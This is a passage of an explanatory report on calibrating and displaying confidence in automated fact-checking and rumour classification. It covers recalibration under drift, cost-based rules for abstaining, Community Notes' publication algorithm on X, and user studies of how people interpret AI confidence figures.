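Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the correct label and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.01, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. The long-run share of misses approaches 10% for any sequence of claims, even one that an opponent chooses, so the method doesn't need exchangeability. But the guarantee is loose until many claims have been labelled. If $\alpha_t$ starts at 10%, the share of misses is guaranteed to be within 9.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 labelled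 claims and within 0.9 points after 10,000. The guarantee also covers only the average over time, so the sets can miss the correct label far too often during one event and be needlessly large during the next.

Brom and Weigang compared nine responses to change in a simulation. An open decision model sorted requests by intent, deciding some cases alone and sending the rest to a reviewer. It was supposed to be right on at least 95% of the cases it decided alone. Midway through each stream of 9,000 items, either new topics appeared or some labels swapped meanings. A wrong automatic decision cost 10 units and each review cost 1, while retraining was free. For five of the responses, the table shows the average cost per item and the share of later periods in which accuracy fell below 95%.

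| Response | New topics: cost | New topics: periods below 95% | Swapped labels: cost | Swapped labels: periods below 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.920 | 94% | 0.883 | 96% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 0.917 | 94% | 0.879 | 95% |
| Retrain every 3,000 items | 0.720 | 83% | 0.806 | 62% |
| Online recalibration | 0.742 | 57% | 0.781 | 38% |
| Reset the threshold every 500 items | 0.668 | 37% | 0.773 | 21% |

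Adaptive conformal inference barely helped, probably in part because it controls how often prediction sets miss the right label, not accuracy on the cases the model decides alone. Resetting the confidence threshold required the fewest labels, but still took 302 per 1,000 items when new topics appeared and 572 when labels changed meaning. Online recalibration improved when Brom and Weigang lowered $\lambda$ from 0.9 to 0.8. The share of periods below 95% then fell to 26% for new topics and 22% for changed label meanings, though streams where nothing had gone wrong needed slightly more labels.

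Rumours would be harder to handle than the requests in this simulation, because a reviewer can usually identify the intent of a request at once, whereas a fact-check can take hours or days. The event may be over before enough labels arrive to update the map. The labels can also be unrepresentative. If reviewers label every doubtful case but only one in twenty confident ones, the classifier will look worse than it is unless each confident case is counted twenty times.

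### Alarms and expiry dates

An alarm can reduce labelling by showing when it is needed. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of methods for monitoring medical systems, describes a method that updates a calibration curve as outcomes arrive and raises an alarm when the error passes a limit. The method also selects recent stable data for recalibration. Such alarms are slow if labels are scarce. One of Brom and Weigang's systems checked about 25 confident verdicts in every 500 items. At 95% accuracy, that sample contains about 1.3 errors on average. At 89%, it contains about 2.8, an increase that is hard to distinguish from chance. When new topics appeared, the system typically took 1,924 items to start retraining.

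Alarms that don't need labels are faster because they use only the inputs or scores. Biswas averaged the entropy of a detector's scores over all the images from each generator. For one detector, this average almost perfectly separated the 14 generators on which its calibration error was above 0.1 from the other seven, with an AUROC of 0.99. For a second detector, entropy was only weakly related to how well it recognised fakes. Another alarm measured how far the scores had moved from a reference set. Larger shifts indicated worse performance on some detectors but better performance on others, so a threshold tuned on one detector would have flagged the wrong generators on another.

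An alarm of this kind can't detect a change in what is true if the inputs stay the same. If a bridge closes on Tuesday and people keep posting the same sentence about it, the scores don't change. The alarm can also react to harmless changes. When Brom and Weigang switched a stream from Portuguese to English, the text changed completely, but accuracy on the confident verdicts hardly changed. Retraining every 3,000 items made the results worse in that case, with a loss of 0.466 per item compared with 0.427 for doing nothing.

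A simpler precaution for a newsroom that uses a commercial model is to treat the old calibration as expired after every update, even if the product's name stays the same. Meyer and colleagues tie their findings to particular model versions and test dates, because a provider's update can change both a model's answers and its calibration.

However, age alone is a poor guide to whether a calibration still holds. Biswas found no significant link between a generator's release date and calibration error after accounting for how well the detector recognised the generator's images. For face swaps, the type of fake the detector had trained on, the error stayed at or below about 0.07 for generators released from 2016 to 2023. A fixed expiry date is a useful backstop, but a newsroom should stop relying on a calibration sooner if there is a model update, a new language, a major news event or a clear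 change in the share of false claims. Until someone has labelled a fresh random sample, the newsroom can still use the scores to decide what to check first, but it shouldn't publish them as probabilities.

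## When should the system decline to give a verdict?

A newsroom that no longer trusts its classifier's calibration can let the classifier judge some claims and give the rest to people. Even a well-calibrated classifier should decline to judge some claims, because a wrong verdict can be worse than having a person check the claim.

### The rule that follows from costs

Suppose a platform can label a claim false, leave it alone or send it to a reviewer. The loss is 10 units for labelling a true claim false, 2 for leaving a false claim unlabelled and 1 for a review. If $p$ is the probability that the claim is false, the expected loss is $10(1-p)$ for labelling it and $2p$ for leaving it alone.

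| Probability that the claim is false | Label it | Leave it alone | Review it | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.0 | 0.6 | 1 | leave |
| 70% | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1 | review |
| 95% | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1 | label |

Labelling is cheaper than a review when $10(1-p) < 1$, or $p > 0.9$. Leaving the claim alone is cheaper than a review when $2p < 1$, or $p < 0.5$. Between these thresholds, the platform should pay for the review. Without reviewers, it should label the claim when $p$ is above $10/12$, or about 0.83, and otherwise leave it alone. The expected cost of this policy is highest at that threshold, where it reaches 1.67, so a review that cost more than 1.67 would never be worthwhile.

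C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between making errors and abstaining in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems. In the simplest case, all errors are equally bad, and abstaining is a fraction $d$ as bad as an error. The system should then answer only if its confidence is at least $1-d$. If sending a case for review is a tenth as bad as an error, the threshold is 90%.

The assumed costs are open to dispute. A false post with ten times the audience might cost 20 to leave alone instead of 2, and the platform should then ignore it only if $p$ is below 0.05. A fixed cut-off, like the 60% below which R2VC answers "uncertain", can suit only one set of costs. The example also assumes that reviewers are always right. If they are wrong 5% of the time, the range of $p$ in which review is worthwhile shrinks from 0.5–0.9 to about 0.63–0.89.

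Miscalibration does harm when it puts claims on the wrong side of a decision threshold. Suppose the classifier assigns a 0.95 probability of being false to a group of claims, but only 85% of them are false. The platform labels them all, expecting an average cost of 0.5. The actual average is 1.5, which is more than the cost of a review. Among 1,000 such claims, the platform wrongly labels 150 true ones instead of the expected 50. If the classifier instead assigns 0.70 when the correct probability is 0.60, the error does no harm, because the platform should review the claim either way. A developer who knows the costs should therefore check calibration most carefully around the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, since the average calibration error can be low even when the classifier is badly calibrated there.

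### Trading answers for accuracy

Organisations often can't agree on how to weigh a wrong verdict against no verdict, but they may agree on an acceptable error rate. They can then use selective classification, in which the system gives a verdict only when its confidence is above a threshold. For a range of thresholds, the developer plots the error rate among the verdicts given against the share of claims that receive one.

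The 1,000 verdicts used earlier to explain calibration give three points on such a curve. If the system answers only at 95% confidence, its answer rate is 60% and its error rate is 15%. Adding the verdicts at 80% confidence raises the answer rate to 90% and the error rate to 18.3%. Answering everything raises the error rate to 20.5%. No threshold gets the error rate below 15%, although the classifier's top confidence implies 5%. Recalibration would correct the confidence figures, but it would change the curve only if it changed the order of the verdicts.

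The area under this curve is the average error rate over all answer rates, and lower is better. It combines the classifier's overall accuracy with how well its confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. A classifier that is wrong on 2% of claims, with confidence unrelated to whether a verdict is right, has an area of 0.020. A classifier that is wrong on 20%, but gives every wrong verdict less confidence than every right one, has an area of 0.0215. An editor could avoid all of the second classifier's errors by having it abstain on the 20% of claims where it is least confident, but abstention would not lower the first classifier's error rate.

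A threshold may look safe on a test set only by chance. In 2017, Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv proposed choosing the threshold using an upper bound on the error rate instead of the observed rate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labelled claims score above a threshold and 4 of those verdicts are wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, but the 95% upper bound is 4.5%. If the developer had picked the threshold in advance, that bound would support a promise of at most 5% errors. Trying several thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, so the method divides the permitted 5% risk of breaking the promise among the attempts. It searches by repeated halving, which takes about ten attempts for 1,000 claims. Dividing the risk ten ways raises the bound to 6.2%, so the developer has to look for a stricter threshold or label more claims.

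This guarantee covers only the claims that the system answers, unlike the usual conformal guarantee. An editor who acts on the system's verdicts needs this narrower coverage. The guarantee still depends on new claims resembling the labelled ones.

### When the top answers all tie

A threshold can separate answers only if their scores differ. In *Beveridge*, Jothi (2026) measured how many decisions a system could make alone while meeting a target accuracy. Beveridge is a family of models that return a label with a probability. Jothi compared them with Jev, the commercial model that Brom and Weigang tested, and with five general language models, on 10,238 questions about business documents, security logs and unsafe requests. For each system, Jothi accepted answers from most to least confident as long as accuracy stayed at or above the target. Answers with the same confidence had to be accepted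 or refused together.

| System | Accuracy on all answers | Accepted at a 95% target | Accepted at a 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beveridge-Large-C | 87.0% | 76% | 93% |
| Jev | 81.1% | 59% | 77% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 81.4% | 0% | 74% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 82.2% | 0% | 71% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 78.1% | 0% | 0% |

The five general models each gave their top confidence score to between 23% and 67% of their answers. For every model, fewer than 95% of those answers were right, and a threshold can't separate answers with the same score, so none of the models could make any decision alone at the 95% target. Jev and gpt-oss were about equally accurate overall, which suggests that their difference at this target came from their confidence scores. But they performed almost equally at a 90% target, so whether a model's confidence is usable depends on the accuracy required.

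Recalibrating the stated confidence would not help, since tied answers stay tied. A second signal, such as agreement between repeated answers, could break the ties. Asking for the probabilities differently might also help. Jothi had each model write probabilities for every option in a single reply, with reasoning switched off or set low. The five models tested don't include the leading closed ones.

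The comparison also favours Beveridge somewhat. More than half of the questions came from Jothi's own document generator, and a generator of the same kind supplied some of Beveridge's training cases, though in other formats. Jothi also read the acceptance rates off the test answers, without allowing for chance. A threshold carried over to another task could do much worse. On customer-support requests, an 80% confidence threshold would hold back almost nothing, because the larger Beveridge model gave at least that much confidence to 98.8% of its answers, of which 88.3% were right. On a public test of typed decisions, the same threshold would hold back far too much, because the smaller model reached it on only 14% of its answers, of which 97.1% were right.

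### "I can't tell" and "the evidence doesn't settle it"

GATE Cloud's "unverified" label covers both verdicts that the evidence is inconclusive and cases where the system abstains. Developers should separate the two, because inconclusive evidence calls for more reporting, while a system that abstains on documents any careful reader would find clear needs improving.

Confusing a verdict of "not enough information" with an abstention can make a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose a system gives that verdict on 30 of 100 claims and is wrong about 12 of them, and it gets 7 of the other 70 wrong. Its error rate is 19%. If the developer counts all 30 as abstentions, the error rate falls to 10% (7 of 70).

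Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tests an agent that can abstain. The agent runs on GPT-5.4, searches the web and scholarly papers, can execute code, and returns "confirmed", "refuted" or "uncertain", the last of which Yang treats as an abstention. The model decides whether the evidence is good enough instead of comparing a probability with a threshold, so a user who wants it to abstain more or less often has no obvious setting to adjust.

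The test had 95 claims, 57 of them true. The agent deferred six and was right on 97.8% of the other 89. A simpler system, which used the same model with web search and answered every claim, was right on 97.9% of all 95. Each system made two mistakes, so the agent made no fewer errors than the simpler system and left six claims for review. Since the simpler system was wrong only twice, it must have judged at least four of those six claims correctly.

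Yang argues that abstention works as a safety mechanism when evidence is weak, and points out that five of the six deferred claims rested on ordinary web pages, news or forums. But most of the claims in the test rested on the same kinds of sources. If about 80% did, we would expect about five of any six claims to do so by chance. The agent also assigned these source categories itself.

The search system was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.010 against 0.051 for the agent. Part of this gap arises because Yang counts "uncertain" as a wrong answer and compares it with the agent's stated confidence. If that confidence averaged 80%, the six deferrals alone could produce an error of 0.05. The Brier score more sensibly counts them as forecasts of 50%. Leaving the deferrals out lowers the agent's Brier score from 0.039 to 0.024, still slightly worse than the search system's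 0.021 on all the claims. GPT-5.4 with no tools did best on the area under the error curve, the measure made for systems that abstain, scoring 0.005 compared with 0.008 for search and 0.018 for the agent.

These rankings are fragile because they rest on so few errors. The 95% interval for the agent's error rate on answered claims runs from about 0.6% to 8%, and the search system's is almost the same. Reliably telling a 2% error rate from a 1% one would take roughly 2,300 claims for each system. The claims were also too easy to reveal much about abstention, because the model got 96.8% of them right from memory. The test can show that an agent told it may abstain will occasionally do so on claims the same model could have answered. A better test would use claims the model often gets wrong and record the answers the agent would have given on those it deferred.

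### Community Notes, where silence is the default

Community Notes is probably the largest public system that routinely withholds judgement. Users of X write notes on misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. X shows a note publicly if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful. A note's status can be "Helpful" or "Not Helpful", and it stays at "Needs More Ratings" if there is no consensus. Because the ratings measure helpfulness rather than truth, an accurate note can fail if raters find it irrelevant or disagree along political lines.

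The main algorithm predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$, where 0 means not helpful and 1 means helpful:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general level of ratings, and $i_u$ is how generously the user rates. The product $f_u f_n$ measures how well the note suits the user's viewpoint. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's appeal across viewpoints. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives the main conditions for showing a note, $i_n \ge 0.40$ and $|f_n| < 0.5$, along with some further checks.

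X has several ways of allowing for uncertainty in $i_n$. *Community Notes by X*, an explanation of the algorithm, describes how the system refits the model with invented extreme ratings to see how far $i_n$ could move. It says that a note must clear the "Helpful" threshold at the lower end of this range, and counts as "Not Helpful" only if even the upper end is low. Technical documentation from X, in a version from March 2025, confirms the use of the upper bound for "Not Helpful". For "Helpful", the current rule in Laprevotte's account applies the threshold to the estimate itself, but the fitting method pulls that estimate towards zero when ratings are few:

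$$i_n = \bar r \times \frac{k}{k + 8.97}$$

In this formula, $k$ is the number of ratings, and $\bar r$ is the average amount by which they exceed the ratings predicted from the raters' generosity and viewpoints. A note with an average of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and one with an average of 0.5 needs 36. The pull towards zero thus works much like a lower bound. Since November 2025, X has also run a second scorer that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

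According to its 2025 documentation, X also holds every qualifying note for at least 30 minutes before showing it, and for up to 180 minutes more if a separate model predicts that the note will lose its status. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 30.2% of 43,782 notes shown up to mid-2024 later lost their "Helpful" status. Showing a note brought in many more ratings, and raters who shared the writer's viewpoint became more supportive while those with opposing views became more hostile. A range estimated from early ratings is therefore a poor guide to how people will rate the note once it is public.

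Opponents of a note can organize votes to return it to an undecided status. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy and was rated helpful after about three hours. The account that had posted the story then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down. About a day later, the note was back at "Needs More Ratings".

That status covers very different situations, as 50% did for the two anonymous accounts. Raters may have disagreed about the note, or hardly anyone may have looked at it. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that 54% of notes with this status have fewer than ten ratings, the effective minimum for being shown. Often no more ratings are coming, although the name suggests they are. Laprevotte identified 178,783 notes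 that failed only the main threshold and would pass it if similar ratings kept coming. Among those at least 180 days old, 44% had received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

### What silence costs

About 9% of notes on X are ever shown, on average 26 hours after the post, according to Laprevotte. Earlier, Fortune (2025) reported on a study of 1.76 million notes, more than 90% of which had never appeared. X should withhold poor notes, but Laprevotte's results suggest that it also withholds many that aren't poor. He tested a rule that publishes a note if the evidence from its raters is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence behind five notes that X had already published. On 857,256 notes, the rule added 35,945 to those that X showed.

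X sometimes asks users to rate notes chosen at random, which makes the ratings less self-selected. Of these ratings, 85.8% were favourable for the added notes and 86.5% for notes that only X's system published, compared with 90.8% for all of X's published notes. Laprevotte estimates that adding the more generous rule to X's system would reduce the share of targeted notes that one hostile account could suppress from 24.4% to 5.6%, but would raise the share that five accounts could get published from 4.0% to 17.7%.

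Reviewers' time is also limited, so Community Notes at X rations it among the AI programs that write notes, according to Miller and colleagues, who work on the system. A program's hit rate is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, divided by its total notes, excluding undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. This rewards programs for withholding notes that are unlikely to be rated helpful. The team's own program drops weak drafts and deletes notes that attract poor ratings. In June 2026 it produced 52% of the notes rated helpful while using 22% of the ratings.

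Delay changes the cost rule. In its comment to Meta's Oversight Board, *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), the research organisation ISD found a median delay of more than 15 hours before a helpful note appeared, while posts get most of their views in the first hours. Suppose the harm from a false claim is proportional to its views, and a share $s$ of those views comes before the reviewer finishes. A review then costs $1 + 2sp$ instead of 1. If a quarter of the views come first, the platform should review claims only when $p$ is between about 0.67 and 0.86. If 40% do, the range disappears, and the platform should label claims above 0.83 and leave the others alone. Laprevotte cites studies in which notes appeared after roughly 80% of a post's engagement. A late review still settles later copies of the claim and supplies a label for recalibration, but for most readers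 it has the same effect as leaving the claim alone.

These drawbacks affect some claims more than others. Chuai and colleagues found that notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear, as were notes on posts by influential users. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) state the broader concern in the title of their study of 1.9 million notes, *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*. A rule that requires agreement across political camps will tend to produce no verdict on the claims that divide them, including false ones. Confidence thresholds can have a similar effect. When Kochkina and Liakata's rumour classifier rejected its least certain verdicts, accuracy rose, but probably because the remaining rumours were mostly true.

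The language of a claim can matter as much as its topic. Suppose a system receives 8,000 claims in English and 2,000 in Swahili, and a single threshold lets it answer 90% of the English claims and 40% of the Swahili ones. The overall answer rate is 80%, but the review queue holds 800 English claims and 1,200 Swahili ones. If nine of ten reviewers read only English, the tenth reads only Swahili, and each checks 100 claims a day, they clear the English queue within a day and the Swahili queue in 12 days. Lowering the threshold for Swahili would shorten the wait but let through more errors, so it would be better to add Swahili reviewers and label more Swahili claims. In some languages the system may not operate at all. Meta's *Community Notes*, a page updated in September 2026, lists six supported languages for the version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Users of other languages can't tell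 from the absence of a note whether anyone doubted the post.

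## What do people make of a confidence figure, and how should doubt be shown?

Users who get a verdict still have to interpret the confidence figure beside it, and professionals find this hard too. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from eight countries, including Poland, India, Nigeria and Argentina. Some of them upload suspect images and videos to detectors such as Hive.

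One fact-checker in India described being about 50% sure that an item was AI-generated until a detector also flagged it: "now the tool is also giving me confidence". It is reasonable to become more confident, but the percentage on the screen doesn't show how much more. Suppose a detector catches 80% of synthetic pictures. If it wrongly flags 2% of authentic ones, a flag should raise a 50% hunch to about 98%. With the 13.3% false-alarm rate that NewsGuard's audit found for war photographs, a flag should raise the hunch only to about 86%. The increase should be smaller still if the same feature, such as odd lighting, both made the fact-checker suspicious and set off the detector.

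Four of the ten fact-checkers did not understand how detectors compute their scores or how to interpret them. "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" asked the director of a Polish organisation. The difference means nine more correct verdicts in every hundred if the classifier is calibrated, but it has no definite meaning otherwise. Another Polish fact-checker said that a grade without an explanation would make him "more sceptical, not less". He wanted a reason, for example that the system was only 70% sure because it relied on a report by a scientist whose papers had often been retracted. Others wanted to see the suspicious frames of a video, or to know what data the developers had used for training. Fact-checkers publish their steps so that readers can repeat them, which a percentage alone does not allow.

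Warren and colleagues interviewed only ten volunteers, so their study can't show how common these views are. They held all the interviews in English in mid-2024 and relied on what people said about their own habits. They heard no new themes after the eighth interview, so they probably collected the main complaints. But the interviews don't show whether fact-checkers would make better decisions if they got the reasons they asked for.

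### Writing out the reason for doubt

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLUE, which tries to supply such reasons for claims that come with two or three passages of evidence. A language model first gives probabilities to "supports", "refutes" and "neutral", and CLUE takes their entropy as the model's uncertainty. It then finds the pairs of phrases, each from a different text, that the model linked most strongly when it chose its verdict. It measures these links using the model's attention weights, which determine how much each word affects the processing of the others. A second model, GPT-4o, labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. Finally, CLUE gives the first model the three most important pairs and asks it to explain how they affect its certainty. Another version also steers the model's attention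 towards those phrases while it writes the explanation.

In one example, the model judged false the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. The CLUE explanation gave a fact-check's headline, which denied that a professor had said this, as a reason for more certainty. It also gave part of the same headline, the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested", as a reason for less certainty, because they match the claim. A careful reader can see that this is no reason for doubt, since the headline quotes those words to deny them. If the explanation accurately describes what lowered the model's certainty, it shows readers a mistake that they could not have seen from a percentage alone.

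Sun and colleagues tested whether the explanations are accurate in this sense, which they call faithfulness. They used three open models with 9 to 14 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2) and 600 cases each from HealthVer, a dataset of health claims, and DRUID, a dataset of claims from fact-checking sites. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into the text, measured how much the entropy changed, and recorded whether the explanation mentioned the new word. Faithful explanations should mention the words that change the uncertainty most, so mentions should correlate positively with the change in entropy.

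With ordinary prompting, the correlation was negative in all six combinations of model and dataset, from −0.03 to −0.13. With CLUE it was between 0.01 and 0.09, and with steering between 0.02 and 0.10. The improvement is consistent, but a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1% of the variation. The test also checks only whether the explanation mentions a word, so an explanation that describes a word as raising certainty when it lowered it would still pass.

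Twelve people then ranked three explanations, two of them from CLUE, for each of 40 claims. A random ranking would have put a CLUE explanation first 67% of the time. The raters put one first 73% of the time for helpfulness, 76% for avoiding redundancy, and 68% for overall quality. Sun and colleagues conclude that people consistently preferred CLUE, but the result for overall quality is no better than chance, and the other two are only slightly better. The raters also often disagreed with each other.

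### Do people decide better?

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, tested CLUE's explanations in a larger fact-checking experiment. The 208 participants saw eight claims, each with a model's verdict, a certainty percentage and two passages of evidence they could open. One group also got CLUE explanations, another got ordinary explanations of the verdict, and a third got neither. For each claim, people chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

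Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The certainty percentage affected their choices, as they used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. But the researchers had balanced the claims so that certainty was unrelated to whether the verdict was right, so following it could not have helped.

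The percentage was also easy to misread. The windmill verdict, "false", had a certainty of 31%, which a reader could take to mean that the claim was probably true. The researchers calculated certainty from the entropy of the model's choice between "true" and "false". If they used 1 minus the entropy in bits, 31% corresponds to an 82% probability that the claim is false.

People relied mainly on the evidence, which they cited for 68% of their decisions, compared with 31% for the certainty figure. Without an explanation, 83% opened every passage, compared with 55% of those given a CLUE explanation and 57% of those given an ordinary one. An explanation can therefore save people reading, but it can also lead them to miss a mistake that the passages would have revealed. The participants were not professional fact-checkers, and the researchers hid the sources' names and told participants to treat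 the sources as reasonably reliable.

McVerry (2026), in *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, reports a study in which 291 people saw headlines marked "false" and preferred some explanation to none. This preference doesn't show that the explanations made anyone more accurate.

In an older experiment that measured belief directly, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, which called 18 of the 20 false headlines false. It called three of the true headlines true and four false, and was unsure about the other 13. Its fact-checks did not significantly change how well people told true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks by humans widened the gap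 in belief between the two by 18 percentage points.

Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 13 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9 points. DeVerna and colleagues count this rise as harm, and for those two headlines it was. But 13 of the 15 headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about were true, so in this set "unsure" was a good reason to believe a headline. A display could have told readers how often such headlines had turned out to be true. Today's models make different mistakes, so the share of true headlines among those they are unsure about may differ.

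The clearest evidence that calibration itself matters comes from a task unrelated to fact-checking. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people identify cities from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but the confidence it displayed differed between groups.

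| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy | People who noticed the miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points | does not apply |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |

When the AI's stated confidence was ten points too high or too low, about 40% of the benefit was lost, and most people didn't notice the error. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on each answer. About three-quarters then recognised the problem, but they also began to reject good advice, so their results did not significantly improve. Warning people that the confidence figures are too high is therefore a poor substitute for correcting them.

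More detail doesn't necessarily help either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people hard medical questions and a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some people saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some a score for each step of the reasoning, and some words shaded by how uncertain the model was about them. Shading made people agree with the model more often, possibly because most words in a fluent answer are easy to predict, so most of a wrong answer carried no warning. Scores for each step made people less likely to search the web or follow the links. None of the displays reliably improved people's accuracy.

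These experiments suggest that people react to displayed confidence without necessarily using it well. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that low confidence reduced agreement with the AI and made diagnosis take longer. That is useful only if the AI is wrong more often when its confidence is low. Even knowing how often an AI is right overall may not be enough for people to use it well. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, but they were right only 50% of the time when they saw its predictions, up from 37% without help. Adding explanations made them more confident but no more accurate.

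### Numbers or words?

The case against showing a percentage is that it looks more exact than it is. Meyer and colleagues warn that users may trust a precise number too much even when the model is well calibrated on average, though they didn't test this on users. In their tests, rewording the request changed the number by 4 to 8 points on average, so someone who sees "83%" can't tell that an equivalent prompt might have produced 77%.

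People also disagree about what the percentage measures. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight chatbot users. Some took a confidence figure as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. Readers similarly confuse the two percentages used by AI-text detectors. One interviewee thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check again.

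The same study included an experiment in which 5,151 Americans each saw one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. On average, participants rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for those marked low-confidence. This gap was as large as the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers, although the researchers had assigned the confidence regardless of correctness. People trusted the chatbot slightly more when they saw the label "high" or "low" than when they saw 85% or 30%. This doesn't mean labels work better, because half of the answers were wrong, so more trust was not always desirable.

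Readers attach very different probabilities to the same word, which is the case against expressing doubt in words. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) cites a 1982 study in which the middle half of interpretations of "likely" ranged from 55% to 85%. The newsroom in the earlier example publishes a report if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. Two of its editors could agree about the evidence but make opposite decisions about a report labelled "likely true", because one takes the label to mean less than 60% and the other takes it to mean more.

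One argument for using words instead of numbers is that some phrases have fairly stable meanings. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that five expressions, from "very likely" to "very unlikely", have similar enough meanings across studies to form a standard scale. But one of the five is "possible", which individual readers interpret differently, so averages can agree between studies even when readers don't. Readers also take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one. This is a particular problem for rumours because many are about unusual events.

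Small changes in wording can matter too. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites evidence that "I'm not sure, but..." makes people less likely to accept a wrong answer, while Villavicencio and colleagues note that "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. A long explanation can undo the effect of a hedge. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that people overestimated the accuracy of three older models, and that longer explanations increased their confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Part of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

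Steyvers and colleagues also found that people were better at judging the answers when the wording matched the model's confidence, so words can convey useful information if developers choose them systematically. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains models to use phrases whose average meaning, according to a survey of earlier studies, matches their confidence. The phrase is then right for the average reader, but a reader who takes "likely" to mean 55% will still misunderstand how confident the model is.

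Putting a rounded number next to a standard phrase reduces both problems. In "Probably false, as were about 7 in 10 similar rumours", readers can see what "probably" means, and the rounding avoids false precision. Most of the fact-checkers' complaints were about undefined numbers, and explaining what the number represents addresses those. But none of the experiments above tested a display like this, so the case for it rests on the known faults of the alternatives.

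### A display for one claim

The table shows what an editor might see for an invented rumour about a hospital.

| Item | Display |
|---|---|
| Claim | Northgate Hospital has closed its emergency department. |
| Verdict | Probably false |
| Probability | About 70%. Of 200 earlier rumours about local services with similar scores, 140 were false. The underlying rate is probably between 63% and 76%. |
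| Labels not ruled out | False, or unverified (the public evidence doesn't settle it). Lists made this way include the right label for about 90% of rumours. |
| Reason for doubt | The hospital's website lists the department as open. This morning a local radio station quoted a nurse who said that ambulances were going elsewhere. The search found no statement from the ambulance service. |
| Last calibration | 1 December 2026, on rumours from September to November 2026 |

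The probability comes with its reference class so that an editor can object to it. If the hospital's staff are on strike, for example, 200 rumours from ordinary weeks may be a poor guide. The editor can see from the list of remaining labels that "true" is unlikely enough to leave out. The list also defines "unverified" so that nobody thinks it means the system abstained. The 90% is an average over many rumours, and readers could easily confuse it with the 70% above it, so a version for the public should probably omit the 90% row.

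The reason for doubt should link to both sources and quote the relevant passages. CLUE's explanations tracked the models' uncertainty only weakly, so it is safer to present this row as a description of the evidence than as an account of how the classifier reached its verdict. The editor can also see from the row that the next step is to call the ambulance service. Once the calibration has expired, the newsroom should remove the probability and the list of labels but can keep the sources.

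Before adopting the display, a newsroom should compare it with a version that shows only the claim and the sources. It should measure how many decisions are wrong and how long each decision takes, since a display can increase trust without making anyone more accurate. In the experiment with 208 people, participants used the evidence most, so the probability may help mainly with choosing which rumours to check first.
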